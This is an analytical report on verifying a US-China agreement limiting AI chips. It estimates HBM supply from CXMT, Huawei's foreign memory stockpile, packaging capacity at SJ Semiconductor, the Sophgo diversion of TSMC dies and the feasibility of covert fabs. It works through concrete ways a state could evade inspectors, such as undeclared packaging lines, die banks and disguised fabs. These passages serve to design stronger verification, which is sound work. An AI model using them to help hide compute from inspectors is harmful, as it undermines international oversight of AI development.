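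Suppose a wafer holds 500 memory dies. About 175 would pass the test, enough for almost 22 stacks, of which about 15 would work. A million working stacks would then take about 65,000 wafers, or 5,400 a month for a year. The following table gives CXMT's capacity in wafer starts per month, according to Wang and colleagues.

| End of year | All memory | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 |
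| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 |

The secret cluster would need 18% of CXMT's HBM capacity at the end of 2026, which would be hard to overlook, but less than 2% of the company's total memory capacity. If CXMT could secretly turn ordinary memory wafers into HBM, the stacks would be about as easy to hide as SMIC's logic dies.

CXMT has had little commercial reason to make that change. Wang and colleagues calculate that a wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as much memory as a wafer of HBM and currently earns a higher margin. They still expect the government to push CXMT towards HBM, and state investors own more than 30% of the company. A government that wanted a secret cluster could accept the lost profit. Customers would probably not notice if 2% of CXMT's ordinary memory were missing during a worldwide memory shortage.

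However, CXMT has to choose between HBM and standard DRAM before it prints a wafer, because HBM uses a larger die with its own design. HBM also requires machines to etch and fill the deep holes, thin the wafers and bond the dies. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues found that CXMT had not yet built the tooling to convert standard lines, though they considered it inevitable.

These machines are therefore the best place to count memory wafers. Most ordinary memory never passes through them. Some large server modules also contain stacked dies, however, so a few extra wafers could have an innocent explanation. Foreign makers such as Lam Research and Tokyo Electron have sales records, as lithography machine makers do, but Tom's Hardware reports that three Chinese companies, Naura, Maxwell and U-Preseason, are developing their own tools for assembling HBM.

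Inspectors would also have to visit several companies. The leading foreign makers stack their own memory, but Patel and colleagues report that in China the packaging firms JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to process and stack CXMT's wafers. An inspector might see only wafers leaving CXMT, and the number of stacks each wafer produces depends on the yield. With 500 dies per wafer, 30,000 wafers a month would produce 375,000 stacks at an overall yield of 20%, and 562,500 at 30%. The difference is enough for about 47,000 950DTs a month. As with logic dies, inspectors would need to count the finished stacks and supervise the destruction of rejects, including stacks that work but are slower than required.

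### What CXMT was making in late 2026

CXMT's actual output seems to be lower than these capacity figures. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in the summer of 2026 that the company had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. In late October, people familiar with the matter told Reuters that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). Only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E met specifications, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests it performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

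A month later, Downing (2026), in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, found that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's forecast that CXMT and XMC would supply enough HBM for 240,000 accelerators during the year. CXMT may have made some HBM3, but in June Wang and colleagues thought it was still struggling to produce even the eight-die version reliably. Huawei has reportedly told some customers that the Ascend 960DT will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which also suggests that domestic supply is disappointing. Epoch AI's forecast therefore looks too high, unless another plant has been making stacks that outsiders don't know about.

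CXMT's public accounts don't show how much HBM it makes. Wang and colleagues inferred that its HBM capacity is small partly from filings that attribute about 99% of its 2025 revenue to ordinary memory. The prospectus for its stock market listing doesn't mention HBM.

If CXMT expands as planned, counting memory will become a weaker check. At 15 stacks per wafer, 100,000 wafers a month would give 1.5 million stacks, so in 2028 the secret cluster would need about 20 days' output. Higher yields would shorten that time.

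### The foreign stockpile

Counting new stacks would not be enough, because China already has foreign ones. The United States announced controls on HBM exports on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. By then, Chinese companies had bought about 13 million stacks, according to Patel and colleagues. Samsung alone had supplied 11.4 million, including 7 million in the month between announcement and enforcement. An agreement would have to count whatever is left as the opening stock in a material balance.

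Epoch AI estimated how much of this memory Huawei still had at the start of 2026:

- It assumed that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
- Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each. Including failed packages, these used 1.5 million.
- It had also made about 610,000 910Cs with eight stacks each, which used 6.1 million.
- The remaining 2.8 million were enough for another 280,000 910Cs.

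Epoch AI then added 150,000 910Cs because it assumed that part of the 2025 production had used smuggled stacks, which left more of the stockpile for 2026. That gives the 430,000 in the table.

The remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so modest errors in either change it a lot. If Huawei got 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, it had enough left for 150,000 910Cs, and if it got 90%, it had enough for 410,000. Forecasts of when the stockpile would run out have also slipped. Patel and colleagues expected it to run out by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI's model puts that in 2026. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) still described foreign supplies as diminishing in late November.

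If an agreement is signed in 2027 or later, the warehouses might be nearly empty by then. Inspectors would need to know whether the stacks had gone into accelerators. They could count the registered 910Bs and 910Cs and compare the total with Samsung's sales records, if South Korea agreed to share them. The weak point would be past packaging losses. At an 80% yield, about 1.5 million of the stacks Huawei used went into packages that failed, and nobody can prove those packages existed if they weren't kept. That many stacks would be enough for 190,000 910Cs, which together have more computing power than the secret cluster.

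The stock is also spread over many holders. Epoch AI assumes that 2.6 million of the original stacks went to companies other than Huawei. Stan relays a report that Huawei has since asked some customers to find their own HBM, so data centre operators and brokers may have supplies too. A million stacks weigh only about 200 kilograms without their trays and would fit in a small room. Anyone who had bought stacks illegally would hesitate to declare them, especially at current prices. China could offer an amnesty with a deadline, after which any unregistered stack would be a violation. It would also need the American government to promise not to use the declarations to hunt for smugglers, a promise Washington might find hard to give.

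Foreign makers could help trace stacks that arrive later. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron together accounted for practically all HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures that Popa quotes. If the three companies recorded a serial number and a buyer for every stack, inspectors could trace an unexplained stack to its last legal owner, but only after finding the Chinese accelerator that contained it.

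### Accelerators without HBM

Even a perfect count of HBM would place no limit on the number of Huawei 950PRs, which probably use memory like that in phones. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 750,000 of these chips, which make up half of Huawei's accelerators and 43% of its computing power, or about 380,000 H100-equivalents. A state could make 250,000 more for a secret cluster without using any HBM.

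These accelerators would be less useful for some work. Huawei's 950PR and 950DT have the same logic dies, but the 950PR's memory delivers 1.6 terabytes per second and the 950DT's delivers 4. The difference matters more when a language model writes its answer, because the accelerator has to read the model's weights again and again, than when the model reads a prompt, a stage called prefill in which each piece of data is used in many calculations. Huawei therefore offers the 950PR for prefill and for recommendation systems.

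Patel and colleagues go further and call slower memory unsuitable for large-scale use of language models and for the leading models trained with modern reinforcement learning. In that training, a model writes many answers and learns from the results, so slow memory slows it down. But a secret cluster could use 950PRs for prefill and a smaller number of 950DTs for writing answers. A shortage of HBM would then limit the cluster's size less than it would limit what the cluster could do efficiently.

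Counting the slower memory would be much harder. At 128 GB each, 250,000 950PRs need 32 million gigabytes, about as much as 2.7 million phones with 12 GB each, which is a tiny share of what China's phone makers use in a year. If the 950PR uses a standard part, inspectors could hardly tell a shipment for accelerators from one for phones, and would have to rely on counts of logic dies and packages. Epoch AI considers it possible that CXMT designed a special memory for Huawei. If that memory fits only the 950PR, it would be nearly as easy to count as HBM.

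The agreement's wording could determine whether anyone counts this memory. Huawei calls the memory in both versions "proprietary HBMs", named HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0, so a rule that used Huawei's labels would cover both. But both are Huawei's own designs, so a rule that referred to the industry's published HBM standards might cover neither. A safer rule would require counting all memory made for a registered accelerator design, as well as all stacked memory above an agreed speed.

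### Memory without a named maker

Downing notes that Huawei ships its own HBM but doesn't name the source. This is a serious gap for a material balance, because inspectors can't check a factory's output if they don't know which factory to visit. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT and XMC make the domestic HBM in the 950DT. Early in 2026, Tom's Hardware called it surprising that CXMT had reportedly sent HBM samples to Huawei, because the Ascend 950 was supposed to use Huawei's proprietary memory.

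The two accounts are compatible if CXMT makes memory to Huawei's design, but other companies or a plant connected with Huawei could make it too. Tom's Hardware lists several new memory plants that could eventually add to the supply. Swaysure has finished a fab in Shenzhen with capacity for 140,000 wafers a month, JHICC is preparing to equip the first 60,000 wafers a month of capacity at its site in Jinjiang, and YMTC may run about 50,000 a month in Wuhan. None of these plants is known to be making HBM in volume. But 5,400 wafers a month would be a small share of any plant's capacity, so a memory count that covered only CXMT and XMC could easily miss a secret supply.

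An agreement could require Huawei to name the maker of every memory stack in a registered accelerator, and inspectors could check by opening a few. The markings and layout of the memory dies would usually show whether two stacks came from the same production line. This would identify the factories that supply registered accelerators, but a state could still use a separate factory for the hidden ones. The count would therefore have to include every plant able to stack memory, whether or not it admitted to supplying Huawei.

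The design of memory stacks may also change. Huawei will present a new HBM design at a conference in San Francisco in February 2027. The paper's title, quoted in Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research*, mentions built-in memory controllers and five whole wafers bonded together. TechNode adds that the design's data connections are twice as dense as those in the HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, but the report it relies on did not establish how close the technology is to commercial production. With more connections per stack, an accelerator might need fewer stacks. If so, any limit on the number of accelerators based on older designs would be too low.

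Bonding whole wafers would also change where inspectors have to count. A maker that bonds wafers before cutting them can't discard the bad dies first. If 35% of the dies in each of the five layers worked, only about one stack in 190 would contain five good ones. Huawei would therefore need far better yields, or spare circuits to make up for defects. Inspectors would find bonded wafers where they now expect loose dies and stacks, and would need the test results to know how many working stacks each wafer contained. Huawei also hopes eventually to bond memory directly to the logic die. Separate stacks would then no longer arrive at packaging plants, so inspectors would have to count memory and logic together.

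## Is advanced packaging a good place to stop diversion?

The packaging plant is an attractive place to count accelerators because it is where logic dies and memory stacks are first put together. A fab can describe an Ascend wafer as a phone wafer, but once two large logic dies and four memory stacks are side by side, an inspector can see what the product is. Checks at this stage would also catch dies that fab inspectors had missed, including those made years earlier or abroad, because a die is unusable until it is packaged.

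However, not every accelerator needs advanced packaging. *核心新股周巡礼系列 9* (Chen and Li, 2025), a brokerage's digest of a packaging company's prospectus, describes two ways to join several dies. Conventional packaging runs the wires through the substrate, the small circuit board at the bottom of the package. Advanced "2.5D" packaging runs them through an interposer, which allows much denser wiring. HBM needs the interposer, but the Ascend 950PR, which makes up half of Epoch AI's forecast for 2026, uses slower memory that may not. An agreement should therefore cover every plant that packages large logic dies, whatever the method.

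### What inspectors could count along the line

TSMC calls its version of 2.5D packaging chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), after the order of the steps. SJ Semiconductor, whose prospectus Chen and Li summarise, runs a similar line in Jiangyin, China.

The line starts with bumping, in which machines form tiny metal contacts on the logic wafers that arrive from the fab. SJ Semiconductor also offers wafer testing. When it tests a fab's wafers, it has its own record of how many dies work, which inspectors could compare with the yield the fab declares.

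Meanwhile, the plant makes interposers on separate wafers by etching deep holes, filling them with copper and printing wires on top. An interposer for the HBM version of the Ascend 950 might measure 1,600 mm², so about 27 would fit on a wafer. A bonding machine places good logic dies and memory stacks on the interposers while the wafer is still uncut. The plant then encloses the parts in resin, grinds the back of the wafer until the copper shows, cuts the wafer up and mounts each unit on a substrate.

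SJ Semiconductor's half-year report, *2026年半年度报告* (2026), mentions final-test platforms for 500 and 1,200 watts. Epoch AI puts a phone processor at perhaps 10 watts, so inspectors who found a row of such testers could be fairly sure they were not for phones.

| Step | What inspectors could count | Why the count might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Bumping | Logic wafers from each fab | Phone wafers need bumps too |
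| Making interposers | Good interposers per wafer | The plant could send spare ones to a hidden line |
| Bonding | Logic dies and memory stacks in each unit | The operator could block the camera or use an undeclared machine |
| Mounting | Substrates bought and used | Server processors and network chips need similar ones |
| Final test | Packages that enter, pass and fail | The designer decides what counts as a pass |

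Bonding is the best step to watch, because a camera above the machine would record every part that goes into every accelerator. The other counts serve as cross-checks. To hide 10,000 accelerators of the HBM version, a plant would have to account for 20,000 logic dies, 40,000 memory stacks, 10,000 interposers and 10,000 substrates. It could report that the packages had failed, but then it would need 10,000 failed packages to show inspectors, who could X-ray them to check that the parts were inside.

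Substrates are a particularly useful cross-check because each design fits one product and the substrates are often made by a separate company. TrendForce names four leading Chinese makers: Shennan Circuits, Fastprint, Redboard and AKM Meadville. Their delivery records would show how many packages of each type a plant could have built. These suppliers are Chinese too, so a government could pressure them to falsify their records, but it would have to keep the false records consistent across several companies.

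### How concentrated the industry is

*How to Catch a GPU* bases its case for tracking partly on TSMC's dominance of advanced packaging, which is hard to dispute. Chen (2026) relays market talk that TSMC's CoWoS output will reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027 (*TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). But Huawei can't use TSMC's lines, so inspectors looking for undeclared Ascend chips need to know how many companies in China could package them.

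In 2024, SJ Semiconductor had about 85% of China's 2.5D packaging market and 8% of the world's, according to TrendForce's *China OSAT SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Raises RMB 5B in IPO* (2026). SMIC and JCET, China's largest packaging firm, set the company up in 2014. SMIC sold its stake in 2021, which was widely seen as a way to protect SJ Semiconductor from American sanctions, but it still works closely with the company (The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China’s race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026)).

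The 85% figure comes from a consultancy that the company cites in its own prospectus. The figure also measures revenue, so it would leave out any packaging that a chip designer does for itself. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei wants to own its packaging as well as its logic and memory production.

SJ Semiconductor's recent accounts suggest that its market share may be shrinking. Its revenue from multi-chip packaging rose by only 2.6% in the first half of 2026, to about RMB 1.83 billion, while Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to almost double over the full year. One client, called "customer A" in the prospectus, provided 74% of SJ Semiconductor's revenue in the first half of 2025. If that client is connected with Huawei, the slow growth is puzzling. Huawei may be sending work to other packagers, using conventional packaging for the 950PR, or making fewer accelerators than Epoch AI thinks.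 Lower prices could also explain it, as could the tight supply of key packaging materials that the company mentions. Inspectors who had relied on the 2024 market share would need to find out which explanation was right.

Several competitors are expanding. JCET is building a plant for AI chips and high-density memory in Shanghai's Lingang district, at a cost of RMB 7.8 billion (Li 2026, *Chinese chip packaging giant JCET plans US$1.1b AI chip packaging plant*) or US$1.15 billion (Shen 2026, *China’s JCET to build new plant in Shanghai*). SJ Semiconductor began work on a RMB 9.8 billion expansion in Jiangyin in May 2026 and on a RMB 10 billion plant, also in Lingang, in June. Tongfu has learned to package multi-die chips through its partnership with the American designer AMD. Biwin, a memory supplier, plans to spend RMB 4.5 billion on memory packaging (Yicai Global, *China’s Biwin Jumps on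 USD670 Million Plan to Expand Memory Packaging Capacity*). Huatian, another large packaging firm, could also enter the business. Inspectors could still cover this many companies, but they could no longer assume that nearly everything passes through one plant.

### Access to tools and state money

Export controls do little to block new packaging lines. Epoch AI lists eight groups of tools for hybrid bonding, a newer method that joins copper pads directly, without solder. Five face no controls, including the bonding machines. Controls do cover the tools that fill deep holes with copper and some of the etchers that make the holes (Lam Research's, but not Tokyo Electron's), while grinders face limited restrictions. Current Ascends don't use hybrid bonding, so a hidden line making them wouldn't need exactly these tools. But a 2.5D line needs many of the same etchers, grinders and saws, and its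 solder bonding is older and easier.

Foreign toolmakers' records would help inspectors for now. At Besi, the leading maker of machines that bond single dies to wafers, China's share of sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI calls such figures a noisy signal because they don't show what the buyers make. But Chinese alternatives are appearing. Naura presented a hybrid bonder in March 2026, and Piotech Jianke is developing others, although it earned only about RMB 1.1 million in the first half of 2025, according to TrendForce (2025).

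China's state chip fund put most of its early money into fabs, but its third phase, which began in 2024, concentrates on advanced packaging, equipment and materials, and AI chips (TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026)). By August 2026, the fund had disclosed only two investments under its packaging heading. One is a stake in Anhui Juhe, which makes substrates and packages multi-die chips. The other is in a company that has little to do with packaging, since its main assets are image-processing and display designs. The fund has also put RMB 450 million into Piotech Jianke, under its equipment heading. So far, the packaging firms' own building plans are much larger than the fund's disclosed packaging investments.

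### A second, undeclared line

A state that wanted to package 250,000 Ascend 950s for a secret cluster would not need a large plant. If they all used HBM and 80% of packages worked, the plant would have to start 312,500 packages in a year, using about 960 interposer wafers a month. Each interposer would hold two logic dies and four memory stacks, so the plant would have to make 214 placements an hour around the clock, which a few bonding machines could probably do. Final test would have to handle only 36 packages an hour.

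Such a line would also be cheap. SJ Semiconductor's prospectus put the planned cost of its largest new project at RMB 8.4 billion (about $1.2 billion), for 16,000 packaging wafers and 80,000 bumping wafers a month. A hidden line would be 6% of that size, so it would cost about $75 million if cost scaled with size. Small plants cost more per wafer, but even four times as much, about $300 million, would be small compared with the $7.3 billion that Huawei spent on fab equipment in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues.

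Packaging can also be done with older lithography. The finest wires in SJ Semiconductor's resin-based interposers are two micrometres wide, dozens of times wider than those on an advanced logic die. A hidden packaging line would therefore not need the immersion machines that inspectors would be tracking.

A secret packaging line would still be hard to build and run. SJ Semiconductor says that advanced packaging is closer to wafer manufacturing than to traditional packaging in the cleanliness, precision and automation it requires. The company announced its 2.5D technology in 2019 and was still qualifying its multi-chip line in 2022. A second line could copy the recipes and borrow engineers from the first, but it would probably start with a lower yield. If the yield were 50% instead of 80%, the secret cluster would require 2 million HBM stacks instead of 1.25 million, a serious loss when they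 are so scarce. Equipment could take most of a year to arrive, since Chen reports lead times of at least seven to nine months for TSMC's orders.

Even so, a packaging line is much easier to hide than a fab. The state might not even need a new building, because it could package the accelerators on idle machines at a declared plant. If SJ Semiconductor's new project devoted its full capacity to them, it could package all 250,000 in about three weeks. Inspectors would therefore have to keep their cameras running on idle lines too, and a shortage of HBM could leave many lines idle.

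Counting accelerators at declared packaging plants would therefore be a good way to register them, but it would do little by itself to stop diversion. A state could avoid the count by sending dies and memory to a small undeclared packaging line. To detect this, inspectors would need to compare the parts shipped by fabs and memory makers with the parts received by declared packagers.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

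The Sophgo case shows what can happen when nobody makes that comparison. American export rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, later ordered 7 nm wafers from TSMC, and dies from those wafers ended up in Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. Sophgo also sold its own chips, which made its orders more plausible, though Epoch AI calls it a shell company.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies. In 2025, Tom's Hardware reported an earlier estimate of two million. Epoch AI values the wafers at roughly $500 million, or about $170 per die on the higher count. At 78 dies per wafer, 2.9 million dies would take at least 37,000 wafers, even if every die worked. The dies would weigh only about three and a half tonnes. With enough memory, and assuming 20% were lost in packaging, Huawei could have turned them into 1.16 million 910Cs, with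 almost seven times the computing power of the secret cluster.

The scheme became public in October 2024, after the analysis firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. In November, the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, and in January 2025 it added Sophgo to its trade blacklist. In April, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

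TSMC presumably knew how many wafers it had made and which design they carried. Its records were wrong only about who would use the dies. Counting wafers would not have exposed this, and inspecting the design would have helped only if someone had recognised it as Huawei's. TSMC had some basis for comparison, because it had made an earlier Ascend chip for Huawei before the 2020 cut-off.

A registry that linked fab and packaging records could have exposed the diversion sooner. It would have shown millions of large dies leaving TSMC and no matching accelerators under Sophgo's name. Shavit's custody rule would then have required Sophgo to account for the missing dies, and TSMC, unlike a fab complicit in the scheme, had good reason to help.

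### What die banks do to the accounts

Sophgo could have answered such an alarm by saying the dies were in storage, which would have been true of some of them. Patel and colleagues say Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies sustained Ascend production through 2024 and 2025. In September 2025, they expected the stockpile to last up to nine more months.

SMIC's dies were piling up as well. Patel and colleagues' forecast for SMIC in 2025 totals nearly 2.5 million Ascend dies. With a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei's output of 805,000 accelerators that year would have used about 1.8 million dies. Even if none of those had come from TSMC, at least 600,000 SMIC dies would have been left unpackaged for lack of memory.

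A gap between a fab's output and a packaging plant's input is therefore not proof of cheating. For logic dies, the material balance would be:

good dies made = dies packaged + dies lost or destroyed + growth of the die bank

Inspectors could check the last term by visiting the bank. Logic dies keep for years, and once inspectors had counted and sealed a tray, they would only need to check the seal on later visits. When the owner opened a tray, inspectors would have to watch and follow the dies to the packaging plant. The owner could object that the size of its bank reveals how short of memory it is, which is commercially sensitive, but the number of registered accelerators would reveal much of this anyway.

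An undeclared die bank would be more dangerous if the state also had a hidden packaging line. With both, and enough memory, the state could keep making accelerators without a secret fab, even after inspectors had secured every declared fab. Dies made before an agreement would be the easiest to leave undeclared, because no inspector would have seen them being made.

### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

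The US government's main regulatory response to the Sophgo case relies on packaging companies. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains. Before the rule, a fab largely had to trust what its customer told it about a chip. Now, if a fab wants to export any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below without a licence, a designer or packaging firm approved by the department must attest that the chip falls outside the controls. The fab can attest to this itself if it does the packaging.

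The attestation covers the number of transistors in the package. The limit is 30 to 40 billion, depending on whether the package contains HBM and on the year of export. A transistor count is a good test because it depends on the hardware, not on the customer's stated use for the chip. At the density of SMIC's N+3 process, the two logic dies of an Ascend 950 have about 90 billion transistors, while a phone die of 137 mm² has about 15 billion.

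Packaging firms matter because a designer could split an accelerator into smaller dies, and the packaging firm knows how many go into each unit. At the same density, a 260 mm² die stays just under 30 billion transistors, but three in one package have almost as many as an Ascend 950.

Under the rule, designers headquartered in China can't obtain approval to vouch for themselves, and CSIS found no Chinese packaging firm on the approved list. According to reports cited by CSIS, TSMC went further and stopped shipping orders for packaging at plants in China, even those of approved firms. CSIS doubts that the Commerce Department has the capacity to check all the information it asks for.

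The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a companion rule on the worldwide export of AI chips, but it left the foundry rule in place. The original timetable let fabs vet their design customers and report on them to the department during a transitional period ending on 13 April 2026. Unless the department has changed that date, designers have since had to apply for approval themselves.

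An international agreement could borrow the rule's assumption that a chip made on an advanced process counts as an accelerator until someone shows otherwise. It could also adopt the transistor count for the whole package, which inspectors could estimate themselves by multiplying the measured area of the dies by the transistor density of the process. Inspectors would also need to look at how customers connect packages in servers, because an accelerator could be split across several of them.

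The American system of attestation would be harder to transfer to China. An approved American packager has good reason to be truthful, since it could lose its approval and the business that depends on it. The state chip fund is one of SJ Semiconductor's backers, and one customer provided three quarters of the company's revenue. If Beijing wanted to keep a batch of accelerators out of the registry, the company would risk more by telling inspectors the truth than by signing a false attestation. Inspectors in China would therefore have to check a packager's attestation by measuring dies and counting packages at the plant.

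## Could a state run a fab that nobody has declared?

The checks described so far happen at plants inspectors know about. A state could avoid them all by making its logic dies at a secret fab and finishing the accelerators on a hidden packaging line. The packaging line could be fairly small and cheap, but the fab would be much harder to hide. The secret cluster of 250,000 Ascend 950s needs about 900 wafers a month for a year, so the state would want a fab that starts roughly 1,000 wafers a month.

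### What even a small fab needs

One lithography machine can print about 2,700 advanced wafers a month, so an undeclared fab would need only one, although a prudent operator would want a spare. The other production steps determine the fab's minimum size. Each wafer passes through dozens of kinds of machine, and the line needs at least one of each, so it would probably have more than a hundred machines, many of them idle for much of the day. They might fit in a cleanroom of a few thousand square metres.

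The fab's use of power and water would not be very conspicuous. Large chipmakers use very roughly 1,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 8 cubic metres of water per advanced wafer. At 1,000 wafers a month, a fab would average 2 megawatts and 270 cubic metres of water a day. A small fab would be less efficient, because much of a fab's consumption does not depend on its output. But even if it used five times as much electricity per wafer, it would draw 10 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories.

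| What the fab needs | What outsiders might notice | How a chipmaking state could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography and other machines | Export records, serial numbers, service visits | Order them for a declared fab, or make them at home |
| Cleanroom | A large windowless hall with heavy air-handling equipment | Convert part of an existing factory |
| Power | A substation and a load that hardly changes at night | Share a neighbouring plant's supply |
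| Ultrapure water | A treatment plant, and fluoride in the waste water | Build next to a display or solar-cell factory with similar waste |
| Gases | A nitrogen plant and deliveries of toxic gases such as arsine | Send deliveries through a declared fab |
| Skilled staff | Experienced engineers who vanish from their old jobs | Rotate them from declared fabs |
| Spare parts and servicing | Regular orders to the machines' makers | Order for a declared fab with the same machines |

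Most of these disguises work only in a country that already has legitimate fabs. A state with no chip industry would struggle to explain imports of arsine and etching machines, whereas China imports both routinely.

Nuclear inspectors can also detect uranium enrichment by taking cotton swabs, because enrichment leaves particles with a distinctive mix of isotopes that a laboratory can identify. Chip inspectors could tell from a fab's waste that someone is making chips or something similar, but they probably could not tell a 7 nm line from a 28 nm one.

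### The argument that covert fabs are infeasible

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that fabs able to make frontier AI chips are currently too large and complex to build in secret. They expect this to remain true for some years, but to change as dangerous AI comes to require less computing power, because a smaller and simpler fab would then be enough. Even then, they expect hidden data centres to escape detection before hidden fabs do, since a fab would be larger and easier to find than a data centre that only just broke the rules.

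Koopmanschap and Barten assert all this in a few sentences and give no figures for the size of a covert fab. They also rely on the supply chain being concentrated, including the Dutch company ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. They don't consider how the United States and China would check on each other, where their argument is most doubtful.

The point about size is weaker. By their own ratio, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, so the secret cluster would need nearly 130 megawatts. The fab that made its dies would need perhaps a tenth of that. At this scale, the data centre would be more conspicuous than the fab, at least to someone looking at electricity use.

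Their ranking does hold for very small violations. One draft agreement they review would start monitoring at 16 H100-equivalents. Two wafers of Ascend 950 dies would reach that threshold, at a 35% die yield and an 80% packaging yield. The finished accelerators would fit in a single room, but the fab that made them would still need its hundred machines. A lower threshold therefore doesn't let a cheat use a fab much smaller than that, and it helps mainly if older, simpler chips become good enough.

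The complexity of chipmaking is a better reason to doubt that a state could run an undeclared fab, though SMIC already makes 7 nm accelerators without EUV. According to The Next Web (2026), one of them, the Ascend 910C, performs about 60% as well as an H100 when running a trained model. So ASML's monopoly on EUV machines would not stop a hidden fab from making accelerators of this class. The fab would still need immersion lithography machines and people who could get a decent yield from them.

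Developing advanced chip production can be slow, even with help. According to Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess*, a Huawei task force spent two years helping SiEn, a little-known chipmaker in Qingdao. By the end of 2024, SiEn had built two more plants but was only running tests at 14 nm, and 7 nm was still a goal. The United States did not add SiEn to its trade blacklist until that December. A secret fab would also have to manage without open recruitment and normal visits from suppliers.

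But the state could start from a process that already works. It could give the hidden fab SMIC's recipes and the same models of machine, then lend it a few hundred experienced engineers. Huawei already does something similar, according to Nikkei Asia's sources, who say it has hired hundreds of engineers who had worked at TSMC, Intel and two leading American toolmakers, and sends them to its production partners across China. Engineers would still have to tune each machine, but they would avoid years of development. Koopmanschap and Barten are probably right about a country starting from nothing, but for China their conclusion depends on how closely someone is watching its machines and engineers.

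### The fabs Huawei is said to control

Huawei's reported network of fabs is the nearest real case. In August 2023, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade body, warned its members that Huawei was building up fabs across China. Huawei had acquired at least two plants and was building at least three more, with about $30 billion of state support, according to TechNode's *SIA raises concerns over Huawei's expanding chip facility networks in China* (2023), citing Bloomberg. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* reported that the plants made or planned to make products including 28 and 40 nm logic, ordinary memory, image sensors and radio chips. These are all far less advanced than an AI accelerator.

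American suppliers need a licence to sell to companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which has included Huawei since 2019. A fab under another name could keep buying until officials noticed its connection to a listed company. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) estimated that purchases of foreign chipmaking machines by Huawei's network grew from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, with more than half of the equipment coming from American companies. They also found unlisted firms building next to listed ones. Pengjin, for example, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a logic chipmaker listed in 2022.

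In October 2024, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked for PXW's sister companies to be listed too, in its *Letter to Secretary Raimondo Urging Action Against Huawei's Clandestine Chip Network* (2024). Two months later the Commerce Department added several, including SwaySure, a memory maker in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) cited a "significant risk" that they would contribute to Huawei's chipmaking efforts. This finding of risk doesn't establish that Huawei owns or runs them.

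In May 2025, the Financial Times published satellite images of three plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. It reported that Huawei ran one and had close links to the other two, which belonged to SwaySure and the toolmaker SiCarrier. Huawei's plant was meant to make 7 nm phone and Ascend chips but would not be fully operational for at least another year, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025). Huawei denied links to SiCarrier and SwaySure, as TecnoAndroid's *Huawei costruisce fabbriche segrete di chip per combattere le sanzioni statunitensi* notes.

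Later that month, the South Korean press reported a larger figure. According to Tsai and Li's *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*, it claimed that Huawei controls seven companies with at least 11 fabs, plus ten research sites. In July 2026, TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) covered a report that Huawei was building memory fabs with SwaySure and had effective control of at least 11 plants. Huawei denied this as well. The 2026 report may simply repeat the 2025 count, so it is weak confirmation.

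DIGITIMES's *華為傳進軍DRAM製造 深圳蓋12吋晶圓廠挑戰記憶體三雄* (2026) reports that construction of the memory plant is just beginning, with a target of 140,000 wafers a month, starting with a 28 nm process. Tom's Hardware had earlier reported that a SwaySure fab in Shenzhen with the same capacity was finished. If both reports describe the same plant, outsiders disagree about whether one of the largest memory fabs in China has been built.

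| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Three large plants went up in Guanlan from 2022 | Satellite images, and reporters' visits near the sites |
| A Shenzhen state fund stands behind PXW and SwaySure | Several accounts agree |
| The network spent $7.3 billion on foreign machines in 2024 | An estimate by SemiAnalysis |
| Huawei runs the plants | Unnamed insiders, former Huawei executives in charge, shared staff |
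| At least five of the 11 fabs can make chips below 7 nm | Unnamed industry sources |

The last claim is hard to believe because SiEn is among the five companies, and Nikkei Asia reported only a few months earlier that it was testing 14 nm production. The claim that Huawei has influence over the companies is much better supported, since several kinds of evidence back it, although influence can fall well short of control. TechRadar calls the American listings "as close to official confirmation as is currently available", but this overstates them because they rest on a finding about risk.

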